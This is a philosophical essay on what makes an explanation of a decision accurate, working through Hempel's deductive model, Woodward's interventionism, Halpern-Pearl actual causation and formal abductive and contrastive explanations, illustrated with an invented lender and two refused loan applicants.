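# What makes an explanation of another agent's decision accurate

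## What it is to explain someone's decision

An explanation of a decision is an account of why an agent chose as it did, such as a court's reasons for a judgment or a bank's letter to someone it has turned down. The agent may be a person, an institution or, increasingly, a machine. The explanation is accurate if its claims about why the agent decided are true. It is hard to specify what this requires, because a false explanation can still be sensible and persuasive. Philosophers have worked on explanation in its modern form since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics and everyday mishaps. Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, after they had built systems whose decisions nobody could understand by looking at the parts.

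The *decider* is the agent whose decision is being explained, the *explainer* is whoever explains it, and the *listener* is whoever receives the explanation. The decider and explainer can be the same agent, as when a judge gives reasons for her own ruling. The fact to be explained, the *explanandum*, is that the decider chose this rather than something else. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger called the explainer the tutor and the listener the tutee, as Wesley Salmon recounts in his history of the subject, and held that explaining requires a tutor who knows the right answer to the question. Salmon points out, and Bromberger knew, that this leaves open what makes an answer right, which a theory of accuracy has to explain.

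### A lender and two applicants

Take an invented lender that reads three entries in each applicant's file. H is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, U is 1 if she uses a large share of the credit on her cards, and D is 1 if she has recently defaulted on a debt. Otherwise each entry is 0. The lender refuses if H and U are both 1, or if D is 1, and grants the loan in every other case:

refuse if and only if (H and U) or D

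Three entries make eight possible files.

| H (short history) | U (high card use) | D (recent default) | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | grant |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse (Ana) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | refuse (Ben) |

Ana has a short history and high card use but no default. Ben has all three. The lender refuses both. The rule determines which files the lender refuses, but not how the lender reaches the decision. A clerk who checks for a default first, and stops if she finds one, gives the same answers as a clerk who always reads all three entries.

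### Describing, predicting and justifying

Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her, and someone replies that the lender opened her file on Tuesday, read three entries and sent the letter at noon. All of that could be true without explaining the refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes the same point with a field guide to birds, which may describe a species correctly in every detail but not explain why it looks or behaves that way.

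Predicting the refusal also doesn't explain it. A broker who has sent hundreds of clients to this lender may be able to tell at a glance who will be refused, without knowing which entries the lender reads.

Justification is the easiest of these to confuse with explanation, partly because to "explain why one made a decision" often means to defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets this use of the word aside as one that theories of scientific explanation were never meant to capture. Suppose Ana's income would barely cover the repayments. That is a good reason to refuse her, but it doesn't explain this lender's refusal, because the lender never looked at her income. An accurate explanation can also fail to justify a decision. If Ben's default is a clerical error, then "the lender refused you because your file showed a default" can accurately explain a refusal that was a mistake.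 In machine learning, a definition by Camburu that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes makes the same distinction. It separates accurately describing how a model reached its decision from giving good arguments for the correct answer, which doesn't depend on how the model decided.

### Accuracy, fidelity and plausibility

Suppose a clerk who has not looked into the matter writes to Ana that the lender refused her because her income is too low for a loan of this size. She finds this convincing, since her income is low and she knows that lenders care about income. But the lender would still refuse her if her income were ten times as high and H, U and D stayed the same. Her low income would have justified the refusal, but it did not cause it, so the clerk's explanation is false. She may also waste effort if she relies on it, takes a second job and reapplies.

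An explanation of a decision is *accurate* if its claims about why the decider made it are true. The clerk's letter is not accurate. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez separates two things that people mean by "explanation": the causes that produced an outcome, whether or not anybody knows them, and an "explanatory text" that describes those causes. Every decision with causes trivially has an explanation in the first sense. Only a text can be true or false, so accuracy is a property of what the explainer asserts.

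*Fidelity* is the degree to which an account matches the behaviour or process it describes. Machine-learning papers more often use the term "faithfulness", which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They reserve "fidelity" for the rate at which a simpler model reproduces the original's decisions. A simpler model can have a high rate and still be wrong about the case at hand. For example, the rule "the lender refuses people with a recent default and nobody else" matches the lender's decisions on seven of the eight possible files but gets Ana's wrong.

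Researchers use "faithfulness" in different senses. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This definition is testable, but the broker's example suggests some caution. Whatever he tells Ana about the kind of client who fails will help her predict, even if he has no idea why those clients fail.

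*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to a listener, whether or not it is accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats it as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, because people explain for several purposes and persuasion is only one of them. Plausibility is a poor guide to truth. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim illustrate this in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) with an example from Edgar Zilsel. People find it easy to understand that a town's morale collapsed after long and heavy bombing, but they find it just as easy to understand that the bombing stiffened the town's resistance. Since they would feel they understood either outcome, that feeling can't be evidence of why one of them occurred.

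Usefulness is not a much better test of an explanation's accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the better-looking highlights, so they do better with the system than without it, even though every highlight is a false claim about what mattered. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgements of an explanation's quality. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so their judgements measure plausibility.

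How much faithfulness matters depends on what the listener does next. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. That may be worse than having no explanation. Some regulations require decision-makers to state their reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets both the wording and the purpose of these regulations as requiring the stated reasons to be the real basis of the decision.

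### Explanation as a valid argument

Hempel and Oppenheim made the first detailed attempt to say what a correct explanation is. On their model, an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion is a sentence describing the fact to be explained, and its premises, which they call the *explanans*, are of two kinds: general laws, and statements of particular conditions that held before or at the time of the event. The model is called deductive-nomological, from the Greek word for law. Applied to Ana it gives this:

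- Law: the lender refuses every applicant whose file has H = 1 and U = 1, or D = 1.
- Conditions: Ana applied, and her file has H = 1, U = 1 and D = 0.
- Conclusion: the lender refuses Ana.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include at least one law without which the conclusion would not follow. They must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test them. They must also be true.

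The last requirement bears most directly on accuracy. They considered a weaker version, that the evidence should strongly support the premises, but rejected it because evidence can change. Under the weaker version, an account that was well supported until later findings overturned it would have been a correct explanation and then stopped being one. It is more natural to say that it was never correct, though people had good reason to think it was. So an explainer can be careful and honest, use all the available evidence, and still give an inaccurate explanation.

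They meant the model to cover human decisions as well as physics. In the autumn of 1946 the price of cotton fell so steeply that American exchanges suspended trading, and newspapers traced the fall to a speculator in New Orleans who feared that his holdings were too large and began to sell. Explaining his conduct by what he wanted can look like letting a future goal act on the present. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that he may never reach the goal. What moves him is a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, both of which he has before he acts, so both can take their place among the conditions in the premises. They also saw how easily people make up motives after the event, and they accepted such explanations only where someone could test for the motive and general laws connected it with the action. (Whether a motive that passes this test is the reason for which he acted is a further matter.)

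One could object that the lender's rule is not a law. Páez raises this objection against a proposal to explain a neural network's output by using a complete description of the network in place of laws. Páez argues that Hempel required laws to be general, whereas a description of one network is a long conjunction of particular statements about its weights. The loan rule is also about one lender, but it covers every file that anyone might submit, and philosophers have never agreed on what separates a law from other true generalisations. We can grant that the rule is a law, since Hempel's model has more serious problems.

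### The flagpole and the hexed salt

A flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow is *s* = *h* / tan θ. One can deduce the shadow's length from the height, the angle and the law about light, and this deduction seems to explain the length. But the equation can be rearranged as *h* = *s* tan θ, so one can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow, the angle and the same law. This second deduction meets all four requirements, yet hardly anybody would accept that the pole is as tall as it is because of its shadow.

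The same thing happens with Ana. The lender refuses only files that fit its rule. It refused her and she has no default, so she must have a short credit history and high card use. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the refusal does not explain why her credit history is short.

The other counterexample concerns relevance. Somebody casts a spell on a sample of table salt and drops it into water, where it dissolves. All table salt treated this way dissolves in water, because all table salt does. One can deduce from that generalisation and the fact of the spell that the sample dissolved, though the spell had nothing to do with it. For Ana, the corresponding premise is that the lender refuses every applicant with a short history and high card use who applies on a Tuesday. This is true, and if she applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows. The superfluous condition leaves the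 deduction valid, but a listener who takes it for part of the explanation will think that applying on another day could help. Salmon notes that various technical devices can keep such cases out of the deductive model. The flagpole case would need rather different devices, because nothing in its premises is superfluous.

Hempel and Oppenheim also concluded from their model that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. One counterexample is that a sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but does not explain it, because a change in the atmosphere causes both. Similarly, if a second lender applies the same rule to the same files, its refusal of Ana lets her predict the first lender's refusal but does not explain it. Other explanations would not have supported a prediction. Paresis, a late form of syphilis,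 develops only in people with latent untreated syphilis, so the untreated disease explains it. But only about a quarter of those people develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Salmon grants that the paresis case counts only against extending the thesis to statistical explanations.

Most later theories took these failures to show that explaining an event involves citing its causes. The pole causes the shadow, but the shadow does not cause the pole; the spell does nothing to the salt; the barometer reading and the storm have a common cause. Defenders of the older model objected that "cause" needed analysis as much as "explain" did, and Hempel held that anyone who makes a causal claim tacitly asserts a law. Some philosophers kept the idea that an explanation shows why an event was to be expected, and looked for a condition to add to it. Others now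 argue that some explanations are not causal at all. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon found two ideas of explanation in Hempel's 1965 essay. Near the beginning, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. At the end, it shows how the event fits into a network of laws. Salmon preferred the second idea, with causes in place of laws. Whatever one thinks about explanation in general, the case for causes is strong for decisions. A decision is an event that something brought about, and Ana wants to know what brought about the lender's decision. One way to find out is to intervene by changing a single entry in her file from outside and leaving the rest of the lender's procedure alone.

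### What an account of accuracy must answer

Suppose a better-informed clerk tells Ana, "It was your card use." He may mean that her card use alone was enough for a refusal, which is false, because the lender grants loans to people with high card use and a longer history. Or he may mean that she would have got the loan if her card use had been lower, which is true. If he told Ben the same thing, it would be false on both readings, because Ben's default is enough for a refusal whatever his card use.

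Such a claim could be true because of the lender's rule or because of the steps the lender went through on the day. The difference matters for Ben, whose refusal follows from his default and also from his history and card use. If the lender stopped reading at the default, the second argument is valid but doesn't describe how the lender decided. A theory of accuracy must also cover what an explainer may leave out. The clerk did not mention Ana's short history, without which her card use would not have counted against her, and it is not obvious whether that made his explanation inaccurate or only incomplete.

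Finally, somebody has to be able to check the explanation. Here the rule is written down, but in most cases the listener has only the decision and the explainer's account of it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), even researchers with much better access to a model rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

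## Causes of the decision

Hempel's model failed because a valid argument can include facts that the outcome doesn't depend on, such as the spell on the salt or the day Ana applied. Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) required explanations to show dependence. On his account, an explanation must answer "what if things had been different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed if the conditions it cites had changed.

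Woodward's main example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Coulomb's law lets a physicist deduce the field's strength from the charge density and the distance, so the explanation fits Hempel's model. But the same law also gives the field for a wire with more charge or one bent into a circle, and it shows that copper and iron wires would produce the same field. Woodward thinks this information about other wires, rather than the deduction, explains the field. In his view, an account is explanatory if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would happen under different conditions.

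The lender's rule passes this test. Ana can learn from it that she would have got the loan with lower card use or a longer history, that a default would not have changed the outcome, and that the day of the week doesn't matter.

### Interventions and invariance

There is a difficulty about how to read these questions. If the barometer had read higher, there would probably have been no storm, since a higher reading would normally mean higher pressure. Yet nobody can stop a storm by fiddling with the dial. So Woodward counts only what would happen under an *intervention*, a change to one variable that works like an ideal experiment. An intervention on X, made to find out whether X causes Y, meets three conditions:

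- It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for the change in X.
- It changes Y, if at all, only through X.
- It is not correlated with Y's other causes.

These conditions are easy to violate by accident. Suppose Ana spends two years paying down her cards, applies again and gets the loan. Her credit history has also grown longer, which breaks the third condition, so she can't tell which change the lender responded to. If she pays off her cards with money from an uncle who also talks to the clerk, she breaks the second condition. A clean intervention would be to submit a copy of her file with U changed to 0 and everything else unchanged.

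Woodward's definition of an intervention doesn't require a human agent, so a natural process can count as one. The definition uses the concept of a cause, which looks circular. Woodward accepts that it can't reduce causation to something more basic, but denies that this makes the test useless. Running the test requires knowing what produced the change in X and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y.

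A generalisation is *invariant* if it continues to hold under some interventions on the conditions it mentions. Woodward's counterexample is "all the coins in my pocket are dimes". Even if this is true, putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime. Likewise, even if everyone the lender refused last month lives east of the river, moving Ana across the river wouldn't change the lender's decision about her. The loan rule is invariant because it still gives the lender's decision when someone changes the entries. It can explain the decision even though it covers only one lender, because an explanation needs an invariant generalisation, and many of those are too narrow to be laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Hooke's law, which correctly relates a spring's force to its extension until someone stretches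 the spring too far.

Some philosophers object that Woodward never says what makes claims about hypothetical interventions true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that these claims need only an ordinary scientific explanation. In the lender's case, the instructions that the clerks follow explain why Ana would have got the loan if her card use had been lower.

Woodward limits his 1997 paper to general facts, such as regularities and averages, partly to avoid known problems with particular events that have more than one sufficient cause. Ben's refusal is such an event, so we need more than that paper provides.

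### The loan rule as a causal model

A *structural causal model* has three ingredients. It has variables, each with a set of possible values. It has an equation for each variable whose value the model explains, giving that value in terms of other variables. And it has a *context*, which fixes whatever the model takes as given. The loan model looks like this:

- Variables: H, U and D as before, and R, which is 1 if the lender refuses and 0 if it grants the loan.
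- Context: the facts about an applicant's life that determine the entries H, U and D.
- Equation for the decision: R = max(min(H, U), D).

Since every value is 0 or 1, "min" means "and" and "max" means "or", so this is the same as the lender's rule. In Ana's context, H = 1, U = 1 and D = 0, so R = max(1, 0) = 1.

The equals sign works more like assignment in a computer program than equality in algebra, because the right side determines the left. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. Setting U to 0 in Ana's case gives R = max(min(1, 0), 0) = 0. Setting R to 0, by ordering the clerk to grant the loan, doesn't change her card use. The flagpole case works the same way, since shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't shorten the pole.

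### The but-for test

Lawyers test whether one thing caused another by asking whether the second would have happened without the first. The table shows this test applied to both applicants by switching entries in their files from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1.

| Entries switched | Ana (H = 1, U = 1, D = 0) | Ben (H = 1, U = 1, D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | refuse | refuse |
| H | grant | refuse |
| U | grant | refuse |
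| D | refuse | refuse |
| H and U | grant | refuse |
| H and D | refuse | grant |
| U and D | refuse | grant |

The test gives a sensible result for Ana. Her short history and her high card use each caused the refusal, and the absence of a default did not. No single entry in Ben's file passes the test. If that meant nothing in his file caused the refusal, the lender would have refused an applicant with three marks against him for no reason.

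Ben's case is one of *overdetermination*, meaning that more than one set of conditions was enough for the outcome. A related problem is *preemption*, where one cause produces the outcome before another can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it plainly broke the bottle.

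One could save the test by allowing "either/or" causes. The cause would then be that Ben either had a default or had both a short history and high card use, since he would have got the loan if neither had been true. That is correct, but it only restates the lender's rule, which amounts to telling Ben that the lender refused him because he met its conditions for refusal.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

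An *actual cause* is a fact that caused a particular outcome, as opposed to one that tends to cause such outcomes. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define it with structural models. The definition is usually dated to its 2005 journal publication. On their definition, an outcome might not depend on its cause in the actual circumstances, but it will depend on it in suitable hypothetical ones. It is difficult to specify which hypothetical circumstances are suitable. A fact or set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if it satisfies three clauses.

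**AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.

**AC2.** One can divide the model's variables into two groups. The group Z contains X and, roughly, whatever carries its influence to the outcome. The group W contains the rest. There are also a different value x′ for X and values w′ for W such that:

- (a) if X is x′ and W is w′, the outcome does not occur;
- (b) if X keeps its actual value x, the outcome does occur, even if any of the variables in W take their values from w′ and any of those in Z are put back to their actual values.

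**AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Part (a) is the but-for test, except that the circumstances may be changed. Part (b) allows only changes that do not bring about or prevent the outcome while X is in place. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, if lighting a match caused a fire, lighting a match and sneezing would also be a cause.

On the 2005 definition, Ben's refusal has three actual causes, each a single entry: D = 1, H = 1 and U = 1. To test his default, D = 1, we can put H in W and set it to 0, as if he had a long credit history. If D is then changed to 0, the lender grants the loan, which satisfies (a). If D stays at 1, the lender refuses whether H is 0 or 1, which satisfies (b). H = 1 qualifies by the same reasoning, with D set to 0, because without a default, and with high card use, the decision depends on the length of his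 history. U = 1 qualifies in the same way.

The clause about "any of the variables in W" is needed because an earlier version of the definition, from 2001, lacked it and could count something as a cause when it wasn't. That version tested (b) only with all of W at its new values. Consider an applicant with a short history and a recent default but low card use. The lender refuses her, and her short history plays no part in the refusal, since it counts only along with high card use. But if we set U to 1 and D to 0, the decision depends on H, so the 2001 definition makes her short history a cause. The 2005 definition also requires a refusal when we set only D to 0 and leave U at its actual value of 0. The lender would then grant the loan, so H = 1 is not a cause. Halpern discusses an example of the same form, in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots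 his own. C does so, and A loads B's gun but B never fires it.

### Halpern's revision

In 2015 Halpern made the definition stricter and simpler. Under his revision, one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. Part (b) then becomes unnecessary, because keeping X and everything in W at their actual values can't alter what happened.

The revised definition changes nothing for Ana, since all the versions accept but-for causes, but it makes a considerable difference for Ben. To show that D = 1 was a cause, we had to imagine that he had a longer history than he did. If we hold H and U at 1, or leave them alone, changing D has no effect. We have to change two entries together to change the decision, and the table shows which pairs do so. The refusal therefore has two causes under the revised definition: the default together with the short history,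 and the default together with the high card use. The default is part of both but is not a cause by itself.

Halpern proves that any part of a cause on the 2015 definition is a cause on the two earlier ones, and he suggests that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on his definition. If parts of causes count as causes, the 2005 and 2015 definitions pick out the same three facts about Ben. But only the 2015 definition distinguishes Ana, who could have got the loan by changing one thing, from Ben, who would have had to change two. If the lender tells Ben that his default caused the refusal, he may well clear the default, apply again, and be surprised when the lender refuses him again.

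The revision also makes causes easier to compute, but Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large model. With three entries we can check every combination by hand, but a decider with hundreds of inputs would have far too many combinations to check.

### The same equations, different verdicts

An assassin has poison but loses his nerve and doesn't put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts in an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But either the antidote or the absence of poison is enough for the victim to survive, and both are present. A fire with two sufficient causes has the same structure, and many people would call each of those a cause. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival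 because survival depends on it in the hypothetical case where the assassin poisons the coffee.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation can't depend on the structural equations alone, and he adds information about what is normal. In the version he later adopted with Christopher Hitchcock, a hypothetical situation can establish a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A world with poison in the coffee and no antidote fails this condition, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause. The 2015 definition also requires information about normality. Without it, the definition would count the antidote and the absence of poison as a joint cause.

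The restriction probably makes no difference for Ben. We can show that his default is a cause by considering a situation in which he has a long history and no default, which is ordinary for a borrower. But with the restriction, causal claims depend on a judgement about what is normal, and the explainer and the listener may not share it.

### Explanations to act on

Ana and Ben presumably want to know what to do next. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) bases his definitions on this use of explanations. (XAI stands for explainable AI, the attempt to explain the outputs of machine learning systems.) He distinguishes explaining why a model gave a certain output for a certain input from explaining what would happen if somebody acted. The second also needs a causal model of the world, because acting on one feature may change another.

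His example is another lender, which grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 therefore has savings of 40,000, which brings his total to 250,000, and he gets the loan. Suppose someone explains to him that this income and deposit are enough. He concludes that he doesn't need such high savings, spends 20,000 of them, and is refused. The explanation was right as long as nobody changed the savings, but it didn't mention that condition.

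So Beckers wants an explanation to state which variables must be left to work as they did. He defines three things:

- A *sufficient explanation* consists of some facts and a network of variables that carries their influence to the outcome. Given the facts, the variables in the network take the same values whatever happens to the variables outside it, so long as nobody interferes with the network itself. A sufficient explanation that holds in the actual case is *good* if one can't remove facts or variables from it.
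- A *counterfactual explanation* gives facts together with alternatives to them. With the facts, it is a sufficient explanation of what happened. With the alternatives in their place, and with the same background facts and network, it is a sufficient explanation of a different outcome.
- An *actual cause* is a fact, contrasted with an alternative, that is part of a good sufficient explanation. Putting the alternative in its place must not give an explanation that is at least as economical.

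Applied to the original loan rule, the definitions give the following.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good sufficient explanations | H = 1 and U = 1 | D = 1; also H = 1 and U = 1 |
| Good counterfactual explanations | H = 1 rather than 0, given U = 1 and D = 0; U = 1 rather than 0, given H = 1 and D = 0 | D and H both 1 rather than both 0; D and U both 1 rather than both 0 |
| Actual causes | H = 1; U = 1 | H = 1; U = 1; D = 1 |

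The fact that Ana has no default illustrates the difference. It doesn't help explain why her file was enough for a refusal. But if she plans to get the loan by lowering her card use, she needs to know that this will work only while she has no default.

The table also gives a sense in which the clerk's remark, "It was your card use," is true even of Ben. His card use belonged to a set of facts that was enough for the decision, and low card use could not have replaced it in that set. Beckers calls such facts actual causes because often no concise counterfactual explanation is available, and they can still guide action. In his example, an applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 would get the loan even on a much lower income. The income is still an actual cause when contrasted with 200,000, because 250,000 is enough without any savings and 200,000 is not. That matters to an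 applicant considering taking a worse-paid job and spending the savings.

The condition about alternatives is needed for cases like an office fire that sets off the sprinklers, which then put the fire out. The fire is part of a good sufficient explanation of why the building did not burn down, because it guaranteed that the sprinklers would come on. But the absence of a fire would have explained the building's survival more simply, without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause of the survival.

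Beckers proves that several distinctions disappear when no entry affects another, as in the loan model. For instance, holding the other entries fixed gives the same result as leaving them alone, because changing one entry doesn't alter them. He thinks real features are rarely independent in this way. In his example, a refused applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. With savings held fixed, the applicant would need an income above 100,000. If savings rise with income, as they normally do, an income above 85,000 is enough.

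Suppose Ben defaulted only because he had run up so much debt on his cards. If we change the card entry in his file, the lender still refuses him, because the file still shows a default. But if he had used his cards less, he would not have defaulted, and he would have got the loan. His card use is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal in a model of his life, but not in a model of what the lender did with his file. Both claims are accurate if the explainer makes clear which one she is making. The claim about the file comes first in an explanation of the lender's decision, and the claim about his life adds an earlier cause.

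### Who chooses the variables?

All of these verdicts depend on which model someone chooses. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. It might seem, then, that an explainer can get whatever answer she wants by picking the right variables.

Sometimes the choice of variables only affects how many causes the model includes. Suppose the lender used to refuse applicants only for defaults, and last year added the condition about history and card use. If the model has a variable for this change of policy, the change is a but-for cause of Ana's refusal. In the model above it can't be a cause, because the policy is part of the background. Adding the variable doesn't change whether H or U is a cause, so the smaller model is less informative but still correct about what it covers.

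Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values a model allows its variables to take. Halpern considers two companies that pour 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. On the 2005 definition, the smaller polluter is a cause if the larger one could have released some amount in between, such as 50 kilograms, but not if it could have released only 100 kilograms or nothing. It is odd that the smaller company's part in the deaths should depend on amounts the other company never released. On the 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause, whatever amounts it could have released.

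The 2015 definition depends on the choice of variables in other ways, as Ben's refusal shows. We model the clerk who stops reading if she finds a default by adding two variables, one for a refusal at that first check and one for a refusal at the second check, which covers history and card use. In Ben's case the first is 1 and the second is 0. Another clerk reads everything and notes whether the applicant fails on the default only, on history and card use only, or on both grounds. We model him by adding a variable for each possible note. The table shows which of Ben's entries count as causes.

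| What the model includes | 2005 definition | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Entries and decision only | H = 1; U = 1; D = 1 | D = 1 with H = 1; D = 1 with U = 1 |
| Clerk who stops at a default | D = 1 | D = 1 |
| Clerk who notes the grounds | H = 1; U = 1; D = 1 | H = 1; U = 1; D = 1 |

With the clerk who stops, we can hold "refused at the second check" at its actual value of 0. If we then remove the default, there is no refusal, so the default is a cause by itself. Ben's history and card use are not causes, just as Billy's rock is not. With the clerk who notes the grounds, we can hold "default only" and "history and card use only" at 0. Changing any one entry then removes both "both grounds" and the refusal.

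One might object that freezing variables here requires imagining the clerk acting as she would not. If the second check is held at 0 and Ben's default is removed, she finds no default and then fails to refuse an applicant with a short history and high card use. The 2005 definition gives the same verdict about her with a more ordinary supposition, that Ben had a longer history. Freezing variables is even stranger for the other clerk, who would have to find a default and ignore it.

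Halpern and Pearl call the dependence on a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think the argument should be about which model better represents the aspects of the world that people want to reason about. They point out that people argue about this all the time, in court and elsewhere. Halpern adds that variables for the mechanism belong in a model when someone cares how the outcome came about. On this view, people who use different models are asking different questions.

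This is a good reply as far as it goes, but someone explaining a decision isn't free to choose any model. Whether the clerk stopped at the default is a fact about what she did that day, and a model in which she stopped is false if she didn't. It is harder to choose between two models that are both true. The model with only the entries and the decision gives the right answer for every file, whichever clerk is at work, but in that model Ben's card use is part of a cause even if the clerk never looked at it.

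I think the more detailed model is the right one to use here if the explanation claims to describe how the lender reached its decision. "We refused you partly because of your card use" is false if the clerk refused Ben before she got to that entry. Whichever clerk handled the file, his history and card use would still have been enough for a refusal without the default. That is a claim about the lender's rule, and Ben needs to know it before he applies again.

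## Which facts settled the decision, and how much each counted

One can explain the lender's rule, rather than the steps a clerk took, by treating the lender as a function from files to verdicts. Researchers in *formal explainability* do this with machine learning models. They define explanations in logic and search for them with automated reasoning tools, so that the results are provably true of the model. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) objects that more popular methods can explain a refused loan in a way that fits an approved loan equally well. The clerk's remark to Ana, "It was your card use," has this defect, since it also fits some applicants who got the loan.

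### Facts that guarantee the verdict

An *abductive explanation*, also known as a prime implicant explanation, is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict whatever the other facts are. Let x be the applicant's file, S a set of its entries, and κ the function from files to verdicts. S is sufficient if

κ(y) = κ(x) for every file y that agrees with x on the entries in S

and S is an abductive explanation if, in addition, no smaller part of it is sufficient.

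Ana's refusal has one abductive explanation, {H, U}, and Ben's has two, {H, U} and {D}. The set {H, U} is minimal even though {D} is smaller, because neither H nor U is sufficient alone. Beckers's definition of a good sufficient explanation gave the same sets, because no entry in the loan model affects another.

Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, describes a simple procedure for finding an abductive explanation. It starts with every entry fixed at its actual value and frees them one at a time. An entry stays free if the entries still fixed guarantee the verdict, and otherwise it is fixed again. In Ben's case, H and then U can be freed without losing that guarantee, but D must stay fixed, so the procedure returns {D}. If D is freed first, it returns {H, U}. Two honest explainers could therefore follow the same procedure and give Ben different explanations, each true of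 the rule but omitting the other.

### Changes that would reverse it

A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of facts whose change can reverse the verdict while everything else stays the same. Ana has two, {H} and {U}, and Ben has two, {H, D} and {U, D}. These are the smallest sets of changes that reversed the decision in the but-for test.

A contrastive explanation names the facts to change but not how far to change them. With yes/no entries this makes no difference, but an applicant whose income is too low wants a figure. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people about the closest case in which they would have got the result they wanted. Their method looks for an altered file x′ that makes the sum

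λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. Here f is the model's output, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two files. The weight λ controls how much it matters to reach the desired output. The answer might be "you would have got the loan if your income had been 3,000 higher."

Such a statement is easy to check, but it depends on the measure of distance. If each entry counts equally, Ana's two options are equally close. If the explainer treats two more years of credit history as a bigger change than paying off a card, Ana will hear a true statement about her card use but nothing about the other option.

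The definition of a contrastive explanation doesn't require the change to mean anything to a person. An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that reverses a model's output, such as a photograph altered in a way nobody would notice. Marques-Silva shows that the changed parts of the input always contain a contrastive explanation. So "the model would have decided otherwise if these forty pixels had been slightly darker" can be an accurate account of what the decision depended on, though few listeners would learn much from it.

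### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {H, U} | {H, U}; {D} |
| Contrastive explanations | {H}; {U} | {H, D}; {U, D} |

Each row of the table determines the other. A *hitting set* of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. For example, a set that hits both {H, U} and {D} must contain D and either H or U, so Ben's two contrastive explanations are {D, H} and {D, U}. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) traces the result to earlier work by Reiter.

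Suppose a sufficient set S shares no facts with a set T whose change can reverse the verdict. Then we could reverse the verdict by changing T while leaving S alone, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. So every sufficient set hits (shares a fact with) every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if S hits every contrastive explanation, then none lies wholly outside S, so no change outside S can reverse the verdict, and S is sufficient. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. By the same argument, the minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

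A fact therefore appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. In formal explainability, such a fact is *relevant* and any other fact is *irrelevant*. The absence of a default is irrelevant to Ana's refusal, and all three of Ben's entries are relevant to his.

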